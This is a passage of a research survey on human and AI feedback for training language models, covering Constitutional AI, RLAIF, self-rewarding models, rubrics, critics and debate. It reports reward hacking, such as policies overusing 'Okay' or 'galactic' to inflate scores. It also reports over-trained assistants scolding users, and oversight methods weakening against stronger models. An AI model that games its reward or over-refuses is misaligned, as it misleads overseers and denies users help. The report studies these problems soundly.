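Annotators disagreed over answers of different lengths, such as one model's 356 words and another's 53 for a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. They also disagreed when a request had more than one reasonable reading. When a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program, one answer described the program's strengths and another displayed a command line. Annotators disagreed about refusals too, including which of two ways of refusing was better.

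More than 75% of the disagreements involved style, ambiguity or similar matters of preference. Deciding what caused a disagreement also takes judgment, and agreement among the researchers was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

Each annotator judged a pair only once, so these datasets can't fully separate lasting differences in annotators' preferences from passing ones. With the 20% error rate estimated above, two people who share a preference would still disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The pairs most likely to show real disagreement are those on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

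Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary reward models on the data. The gap between the two answers' scores was similar whether annotators disagreed or agreed about the pair. Using small gaps to identify the divisive pairs would have worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority verdict did not fix this. A policy trained on such scores learns to give one group's preferred answer as confidently as an answer that everybody prefers.

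### What more labels can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to have several people judge each pair of answers and take the majority vote. How well this works depends on why the annotators disagree. If each annotator has an independent 20% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%.

If nobody makes errors, but 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a majority vote among five annotators will choose the short answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 will choose it about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the result more predictable but removes almost every trace of the 40%. For this reason, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to study, and it cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase differences between annotators.

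By the same arithmetic, if a wrong answer fools 60% of annotators, a majority vote of 101 people will approve it about 98% of the time. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task seem to have shared mistakes of this kind. To catch such mistakes, a developer needs better-informed judgments from people with more time, more expertise or help such as AI-written critiques.

Pooling annotators' judgments works well when their errors are mostly random. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in AI answers, discarded judgments from people who failed attention checks, split the remaining data into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them. This shows that the averages are stable, but individuals could still disagree, because a 60–40 split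 in opinion would also appear in both halves.

Individual annotators can also agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 AI answers, and their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Correlations this high are easier to reach when answers differ widely in quality, but developers of strong models increasingly have to compare answers of similar quality.

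*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts agreed with one another more than with crowdworkers, by 0.17 on the kappa scale. How much experts agree also depends heavily on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement was high on how soothing a reply was (0.80), lower on how far it reframed the problem (0.69), and lower still on endorsement (0.40).

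Shared training and instructions don't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to score 360 AI answers about mental health. Their agreement on the eight criteria was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum acceptable level. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical approach that explained their scores. Adding a fourth psychiatrist would make the average score more stable, but it wouldn't settle which approach the model should follow.

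## How does an AI judge replace human preference labels?

A developer can replace the annotator with a language model that chooses between answers, and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers did this first for labels about harm, then for other labels, and then had the model being trained judge its own answers. DeepSeek and other developers have since moved to rubrics, which list what the judge should look for in each answer.

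### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic had two sets of human comparisons for training its assistants, one about which answer was more helpful and one about which was less harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced the harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. The model worked from 16 written principles, one of which told it to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers chose the principles ad hoc and thought a wider group should eventually rewrite them.

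The first half of the method produces better answers for a model to imitate:

1. A model that Anthropic has trained only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to draw out bad behavior, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. It typically goes along with the request.
2. An instruction, which comes from a randomly drawn principle, asks the model to criticize its own answer. In the wifi case, it writes that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal.
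3. Another instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against hacking.
4. The model repeats the criticism and the rewriting, with a newly drawn principle each time, until it has written four revisions.
5. Anthropic trains a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Anthropic ran this process on 182,831 prompts, producing about 730,000 revisions. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made hardly any difference to harmlessness with large models. Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, although an inaccurate criticism explains little about why the rewritten answer is better.

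In the second half, a separate feedback model replaces the annotators. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. The feedback model then reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The researchers measure the probability it assigns to each letter as its reply and use these probabilities as the label. This is called a soft label because it records how strongly the feedback model favors an answer, as well as which one it favors.

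Suppose the feedback model puts 60% on A. The reward model's penalty for this pair is then

−0.6 × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.4 × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

The penalty is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 60% chance of winning, which happens when A scores about 0.41 higher than B. If the label gave A a 100% chance, the penalty would keep shrinking as A's score rose further above B's. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with all-or-nothing ones. When they had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, the penalty for any single label is lowest when the two scores differ by no more than about 0.41. Without it, policies learned to give more extreme responses.

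Anthropic trained one reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. People still supplied 43% of the comparisons. They also supplied the helpfulness labels used to train the model that wrote the first answers, and a few worked examples of the feedback model's task.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Some of this advantage probably came from different instructions to workers and not from the AI labels. The workers who compared the assistants were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections to one that dodged the question. The workers who produced the older harm labels had simply picked the more harmless answer, which taught the assistant trained on those labels to be evasive.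 AI labels do make it easier to change what an assistant is taught. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive answers, it could rewrite a principle and generate new labels instead of collecting new ones from people.

Too much training could also make policies overapply the principles. These policies scolded users or ended their replies to most harmful prompts with stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

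### RLAIF

Constitutional AI left open how AI labels compare with human ones when nothing else changes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took pairs of Reddit post summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies that people had already compared, and had a language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. For each of the three tasks, they trained one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

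To label a pair of summaries, the judge reads the instructions, the original post and the summaries, marked 1 and 2, and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then ask it which summary is better and use the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, as in Constitutional AI. Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeat the comparison with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.

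If the judge gives summary A 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is the average, 70% for A. A judge that always put 80% on whichever summary came first would give A 80% and then 20%, and the label would be 50%. Swapping the order stops this bias from favoring either summary, but the resulting label contains no information about which summary is better. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS, did so for 56%.

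The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF, with PaLM 2 XS as the policy. Human evaluators then compared the policies. The figures in brackets are the estimated win rates if the answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF beats the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF beats the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

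The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. On summaries, length accounts for more than half of each method's lead over the starting model, but it helped both about equally. On harmlessness, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs. Human annotators agreed with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, but PaLM 2 L was tested only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which inflates its score. On the other two tasks, its agreement was about 70%. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted held-out human choices less well than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful replies). It is a little odd, then,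 that the policies performed equally well. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good a policy it will produce. The policy may also have been too small for better labels to make much difference.

They estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes GPT-4's prices at the time, with 830 tokens to read and 61 to write for each comparison, done twice because of the swap. The human figure applies Google's rate for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, to 304 words of reading. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge.

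At those prices, 100,000 labels cost $6,000 from the model and $67,000 from people. A large developer can afford either, so speed is probably the more important benefit for ordinary comparisons. The savings matter more when the alternative is an expert on $111 an hour, but the AI judge's work is also harder for a developer to check in those cases.

The AI labels still depended on some human labels. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of prompting the judge and chose the one that agreed best with a sample of human labels, 3,000–4,000 examples per task. Some sensible-looking methods lowered agreement. Showing the judge worked examples did so on summaries, and having it reason 16 times and averaging the results reduced agreement from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. They could not easily have found this out without human labels to test against. Training on human and AI labels together did no better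 than training on human labels alone.

They also tried leaving out the reward model, a method they called direct RLAIF. The judge reads each of the policy's answers during training and rates it from 1 to 10. Instead of taking a single rating, the researchers weight every rating by its probability. If the judge puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the answer scores

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

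They then rescale this score to a reward between −1 and 1. The judge avoids a problem with reward models, which become less accurate as the policy moves away from the earlier version whose answers they were trained on. Evaluators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size 60% of the time, or an estimated 56% at equal length. Direct RLAIF takes more computation, because a full language model has to read every answer the policy writes.

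### Models that judge their own answers

For helpful replies, the judge in direct RLAIF was an exact copy of the policy at the start of training. The policy then changed while the judge stayed as it was. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change as well, by using a single model for both jobs. They worked at Meta and New York University with Llama 2 70B, and their method goes as follows:

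1. Train the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer.
2. Have a separate, fixed model write new prompts.
3. Have the model in training write four answers to each prompt.
4. Have the same model score every answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and average the scores.
5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, drop the pair if they tie, and train the model on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization.
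6. Go back to step 2 with the improved model.

The evaluation examples in step 1 depend indirectly on human judgment. The model wrote the explanations and scores, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers as human annotators had.

Yuan and colleagues ran the loop twice, using 3,964 pairs the first time and 6,942 the second. The share of prompts on which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. However, the average answer more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favor long answers, so the researchers acknowledged that length may explain some of the gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved, which they took as a sign that the loop mostly helps a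 model use its existing knowledge better.

The model also became a better judge, mostly from training on 1,630 evaluation examples based on human judgments. These raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs, and two rounds of self-training added another 3 points. The wording of the scoring instructions had an even larger effect. Without the evaluation examples, the model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs when it used a different five-point scale.

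Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, and two rounds are too few to see when. They did no safety evaluation. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the process mathematically with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

r(answer) = log π(answer | prompt)

The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer, so an answer with a probability of 2% earns log 2, or about 0.69, more than one with a probability of 1%. Training on this reward makes a model more consistent with itself, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites experiments in which it beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Because the reward uses no information from outside the model, it can help when the model's most likely answer is usually right, but it makes a confidently wrong model more confident in its wrong answers.

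### Rubrics and generative reward models

A judge asked only which answer is better has to decide what "better" means for each prompt. A rubric defines it in advance. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as growing out of AI judging and extending reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. Rubrics are often used with generative reward models, which write an evaluation before giving a verdict, whereas the reward models used for InstructGPT return only a number.

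Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use a typical scoring rule. A judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points, and the score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the number of points the answer earned on that criterion. Suppose a user wants a letter asking their landlord to repair a broken boiler, and a judge scores two drafts.

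| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the fault and when it began | 5 | yes (1) | part (0.5) |
| Asks for a repair by a definite date | 3 | part (0.5) | yes (1) |
| Keeps a polite tone | 2 | no (0) | yes (1) |

Draft A scores (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.65, and draft B scores (2.5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.75, so training favors B. With weights of 7, 2 and 1, the same marks from the judge would have given A the win by 0.80 to 0.65. The weights therefore determine how some disagreements are settled that annotators used to settle by choosing, and whoever sets the weights has considerable influence over the policy.

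Marking each criterion separately can miss how an answer works as a whole, so Weng and colleagues also have the judge give an overall mark out of 10. A program checks requirements such as word limits. If the three parts have equal weight, and draft B scores 0.75 on the separate criteria, gets 7 out of 10 overall and stays within its word limit, its final reward is (0.75 + 0.7 + 1) / 3, or about 0.82.

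One study used no human preference labels. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts before training began, without seeing any answers, and a smaller model used the rubrics to score the answers. Reinforcement learning on the combined reward raised the average scores of four policies on five public tests by 4.7 to 8.7 points. A rubric written in advance doesn't have to change when the policy does, and it applies the same criteria to every answer to a prompt. People still designed the templates GPT-5 used, and two of the three sources of prompts were existing datasets.

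Other researchers bring back human preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on long research reports. Writing a separate rubric for every question would take an expert considerable time, so the team instead had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare two reports on each of more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts judged every pair, and the majority decided the label.

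Lv and colleagues then trained a rubric generator with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a rubric, an AI judge uses it to score the two reports, and the generator gets +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. It loses a point if the rubric is malformed, and another AI judge adds a reward for rubrics that look coherent and complete. On comparisons the generator had not seen, the judge picked the experts' preferred report more often with its rubrics than with those from an ordinary prompted model. Training requires at least 15,000 expert judgments, but the trained generator can then write rubrics for new questions without an expert. The method also builds the majority's view into every rubric, so it has the same drawbacks as other majority votes when opinions are divided.

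People can also supply reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human-written critiques to improve a generative reward model. During training, a second model lists one to five points that a good comparison of two answers should address. A third model checks the reward model's written evaluation against this list without seeing which answer the reward model chose. The reward model is scored on its reasoning as well as its verdict, so a lucky guess with irrelevant reasons scores lower than a well-argued choice.

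### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses generative reward models at a very large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek uses simple automatic checks for tasks that are easy to verify, such as programs with test cases. For tasks that are hard to verify, it has replaced the usual reward model, which needs "extensive human annotation", with a generative one.

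DeepSeek prepares training data with rubrics, which a generative reward model uses to evaluate the policy's outputs. The same network serves as both policy and reward model. Reinforcement learning trains it to answer and judge better, so its reasoning ability carries over into its evaluations, according to the developers. They claim "superior performance with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

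DeepSeek's method resembles the self-rewarding models that Yuan and colleagues built in 2024, but it trains the judging directly. They taught their model to judge only at the start, and its judging later improved as a side effect of training it to answer. DeepSeek also builds a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or programming, and then trains a single final model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists. Human annotations may therefore reach the final model indirectly, first through the judge and then through a specialist.

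*DeepSeek-V4* gives very little detail to support the claim about annotations. Its description of the method doesn't say how many human annotations, annotators or rubrics there were, or whether people or models wrote the rubrics. It has no figures comparing the new reward model with an ordinary one, so it isn't clear what the performance is superior to. "Minimal" could mean a few hundred labels or a hundred thousand, since even a hundred thousand would be few next to Llama 2's 1.4 million.

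The description also doesn't explain how DeepSeek decides whether a judgment is correct when it trains the judge. The human annotations presumably help, and if so they matter more than their number suggests, because each one affects how the judge scores many answers. Using one network to both answer and judge is risky, because if it starts to score its own habits more generously, the policy's reward will rise without its answers improving. The network may also fail to notice, when judging, the same kinds of errors it makes when answering. DeepSeek may well have safeguards against this, but the description doesn't mention any.

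Like DeepSeek, the Kimi team, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, uses rubrics. An AI judge checks each answer against a set of them to determine the reward, according to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

### How rubrics fail

The easiest way to get a rubric is to have the judge write its own, and on difficult comparisons this hardly helps. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, report results on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs chosen because superficial features often mislead judges. The same judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, picked the right answer in the following shares of cases:

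| Rubric the judge used | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Its own | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Human-written | 83.1% | 92.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B could apply good criteria when people supplied them, but it was poor at coming up with its own. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4, didn't solve the problem. It got 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own, while guessing would give about 50%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary cases, since RubricBench consists of deliberately hard ones, but hard cases are where a judge most needs the help.

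Sun and colleagues think the reason is that models write rubrics that describe good answers in general. Most competent answers are clear and complete, so criteria such as clarity and completeness don't separate them. People are more likely to write criteria about whatever differs between the two answers, such as whether a safety warning is present.

Their remedy starts from about 36,600 existing preference comparisons. A model looks at the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and proposes criteria that tell them apart. The method collects these criteria in a bank, learns a weight for each, and looks for new ones wherever the current bank gets a pair wrong or nearly wrong. For a new prompt, it picks six criteria from the bank without looking at the answers. With these, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%, almost as good as with human rubrics, though it still lagged on safety (83.8% against 92.5%).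 No one had to write a rubric, but the method still needs recorded preferences to learn which criteria matter.

A good rubric can still become a bad target once a policy trains on it. In the boiler example, a policy could learn to put a deadline and a courteous closing line in every letter, even when a deadline makes no sense. It might also leave out something important that is missing from the rubric, such as the tenant's phone number. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought, or were prompted, to write down.

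Rubrics can also stop working without anyone exploiting them. Many current training methods have the policy write several answers to a prompt and reward each answer by how far it scores above the group's average. If all the answers satisfy every criterion, they all score 1, so none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the answers differ in quality. Weng and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for criteria that distinguish between broadly acceptable answers.

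Baldo and colleagues measured policies exploiting their rewards, which came from models trained on preferences, not from rubrics. They trained one policy to reply as a counselor, using a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences, and another to write stories, using one built on readers' preferences. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on separate tests of quality rose and then fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

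These experiments don't show how often policies exploit rubrics. But the over-trained assistants in Constitutional AI gave stock reassurances, which shows that a policy can also overdo qualities that people asked for in writing.

The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose is itself a kind of rubric, one that grows during training. Every five rounds, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks each answer against the list, and each habit it finds costs 0.5 points:

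reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized habits

An answer that scores 2.0 but shows two of the habits receives a reward of 1.0. With these penalties, the counselor finished at 3.80 and the story writer at 60.5. Both were still slightly below their peaks, so the penalties delayed the decline more than they prevented it. The researchers also retrained the counselor's reward model on the habits they had found, but the policy still learned to exploit the retrained model. A rubric written before training would have been unlikely to catch these habits, because nobody would have thought to forbid the word "galactic" before seeing it overused in the stories.

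## How can AI help people judge instead of replacing them?

A developer can leave the verdict to a person and have AI do part of the work, such as looking for errors or gathering evidence. This makes sense if AI does the hard part. A programmer might need an hour to find a security hole in a long program, but only a few minutes to confirm it once someone points to the line.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

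Bowman and colleagues wanted to test this kind of help before AI systems outperform specialists. Their design uses tasks that specialists do well but that ordinary people and current AI systems can't do reliably alone. Ordinary people try the tasks with AI help, and researchers compare their answers with the specialists' to see whether the help worked.

In an experiment with a chat assistant, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages that participants had too little time to read. People with the assistant did substantially better than both people without it and the assistant alone.

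Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On MMLU, participants who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

With that strategy, a participant and an assistant can score higher together than either would alone, even if the participant never evaluates the assistant's answers. Suppose the participant knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions, and the assistant is right 70% of the time on any set of questions. Alone, the participant gets an average of 20 + 80/4 = 40 right by guessing on the other 80, and the assistant gets 70. If the participant follows the assistant on those 80 instead, together they get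 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76. The advantage disappears if a better assistant also knows the 20 answers the participant knows. Recchia and colleagues don't think this explains the QuALITY result, where people and the assistant may have had different skills to combine.

### Critiques

A critic model reads an answer and lists what is wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review programs written by ChatGPT. A human reviewer sees the user's request, the program and CriticGPT's comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a certain directory, and it checked whether the file's path began with the directory's name. CriticGPT commented that a directory with a similar name would pass the check.

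It is hard to train a critic on ordinary answers because contractors may not know which errors a critique has missed. OpenAI therefore had contractors plant the errors:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into a program and describes it, as if they had found it in a review. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares several critiques of the program and rates, among other things, whether each one mentions the planted bug.
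3. OpenAI trains a reward model on these ratings and trains the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

A critic that comments on everything will catch more real bugs, but it will also invent more. OpenAI controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and picking the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

where m sets how much a longer critique is worth. Suppose one critique scores 1.3 and quotes two passages, and another scores 1.0 and quotes four. With m = 0.1 the shorter one wins by 1.5 to 1.4, and with m = 0.2 the longer one wins by 1.8 to 1.7.

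Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with ChatGPT's own errors. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their gaps in knowledge of some programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could outperform the models, but these contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

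The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. But the teams caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so people mostly contributed by removing invented ones. That helps in training, where an invented bug would penalize a correct program, but it does little about bugs the critic misses.

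### Recursive reward modeling

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which developers first train models on tasks that people can judge. These models then help people judge a harder task, and the resulting labels train a more capable model, which can help with a still harder task.

Suppose a person has to judge a 300-page safety report on a bridge. One AI assistant checks the calculations, another compares the citations with their sources, and a third looks for missing risks. The person sees the report and the assistants' findings, then decides how good the report is. This should be easier than judging the report unaided. People can also train each assistant, because checking one calculation or citation is a much smaller job than judging the whole report.

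CriticGPT amounts to one round of recursive reward modeling. People judged critiques, their judgments were used to train a critic, and the critic then helped people judge programs. There is much less evidence for longer chains. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, list recursive reward modeling among the proposals that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Errors could also carry over from round to round. If an assistant that checks citations overlooks a certain kind of misquotation, people who rely on the assistant will reward reports that contain such misquotations, and a model trained on those rewards may help judge the next task.

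### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Rewarding the winner encourages each system to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to decide whether a flaw that one debater points out is real, rather than search a long argument for it. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If a debater can make a false argument look as good as its refutation, the judge gains nothing from hearing both.

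Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. They assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

In an influential 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Their debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Many early debate experiments had this setup, mostly with questions about short science fiction stories. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whichever side they argued. Jain and colleagues reviewed this and similar studies and concluded that judges gain little from debate when the debaters have no information that the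 judge lacks.

In a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single consultant instead. The study had 507 participants across five experiments.

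| What people judged with | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Going by the percentages, 92 people judged the debates in the first row, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. On that evidence alone, they may have been no better than guessing after the debate. The weighted votes did better, but the researchers calculated them afterwards from individual judgments rather than running a separate experiment. Letting people discuss the debate did not help (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

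Confident judgments were more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train only on the high-confidence judgments, but would have to discard about 72% of the total.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that techniques such as jargon and extra length moved people towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Debate may also become less reliable as models get stronger, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which every oversight method tested succeeded less often against stronger systems.

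### When people follow a wrong assistant

The main objection to AI assistance is that people tend to accept what the assistant tells them, even when it is wrong. The AI is then in effect making the judgment. In consultancy experiments, the AI argues for the wrong side half the time, so judges have little reason to trust it. Real evaluators, however, will usually know that the model is right more often than not, and may know or guess which answer it favors.

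Recchia and colleagues tested people under these more realistic conditions, telling them that the AI was usually but not always correct. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered each question before and after talking to a language model. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

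Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. They could somewhat tell good answers from bad ones. On average, someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 82% when it was right and about 69% when it was wrong. Some people caught the model's mistakes by asking the same question in different ways until it contradicted itself, though this would not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

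Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different (73% versus 69%).

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, showed them GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. About half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Their accuracy was 73% with these lists and 74% without, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so better suggestions might have improved accuracy.

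The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who checks those will find support without reaching the mistake. Later participants received $15 for each correct answer, but they also became more confident in wrong ones.

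Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and got 73% right. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered anyone's score, but it helped little on average.

Following the assistant often makes sense for the individual, since someone who cannot do better than 75% should accept the answer of a model that can. But the developer already has the model's answer, and a person who always agrees with it adds no information about when it is wrong. A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarize, found the same pattern more broadly. People and AI together usually did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when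 the people were better than the AI.

### Asking people only where the AI is unsure

If combinations of people and AI work best where people are better than AI, a developer can try to find those cases and send only those to people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and these labels served as the ground truth.

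Their AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the correctly formatted results. They measured confidence as the share of those results that agreed with this verdict. If 20 of 33 correctly formatted results called a sentence accurate, the confidence was about 61%.

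The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited through Prolific, who had no special training in fact-checking, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

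The accuracy of the combination is a weighted average:

accuracy = s × H + (1 − s) × A

In this formula, s is the share of sentences that people judge, H is their accuracy on those, and A is the AI's accuracy on the rest. People judged 14.6% of the sentences with 71.3% accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on the others works out to about 92.4%, so overall accuracy is 0.146 × 0.713 + 0.854 × 0.924, or about 89.3%. This was significantly better than the AI alone, though by only 1.6 points.

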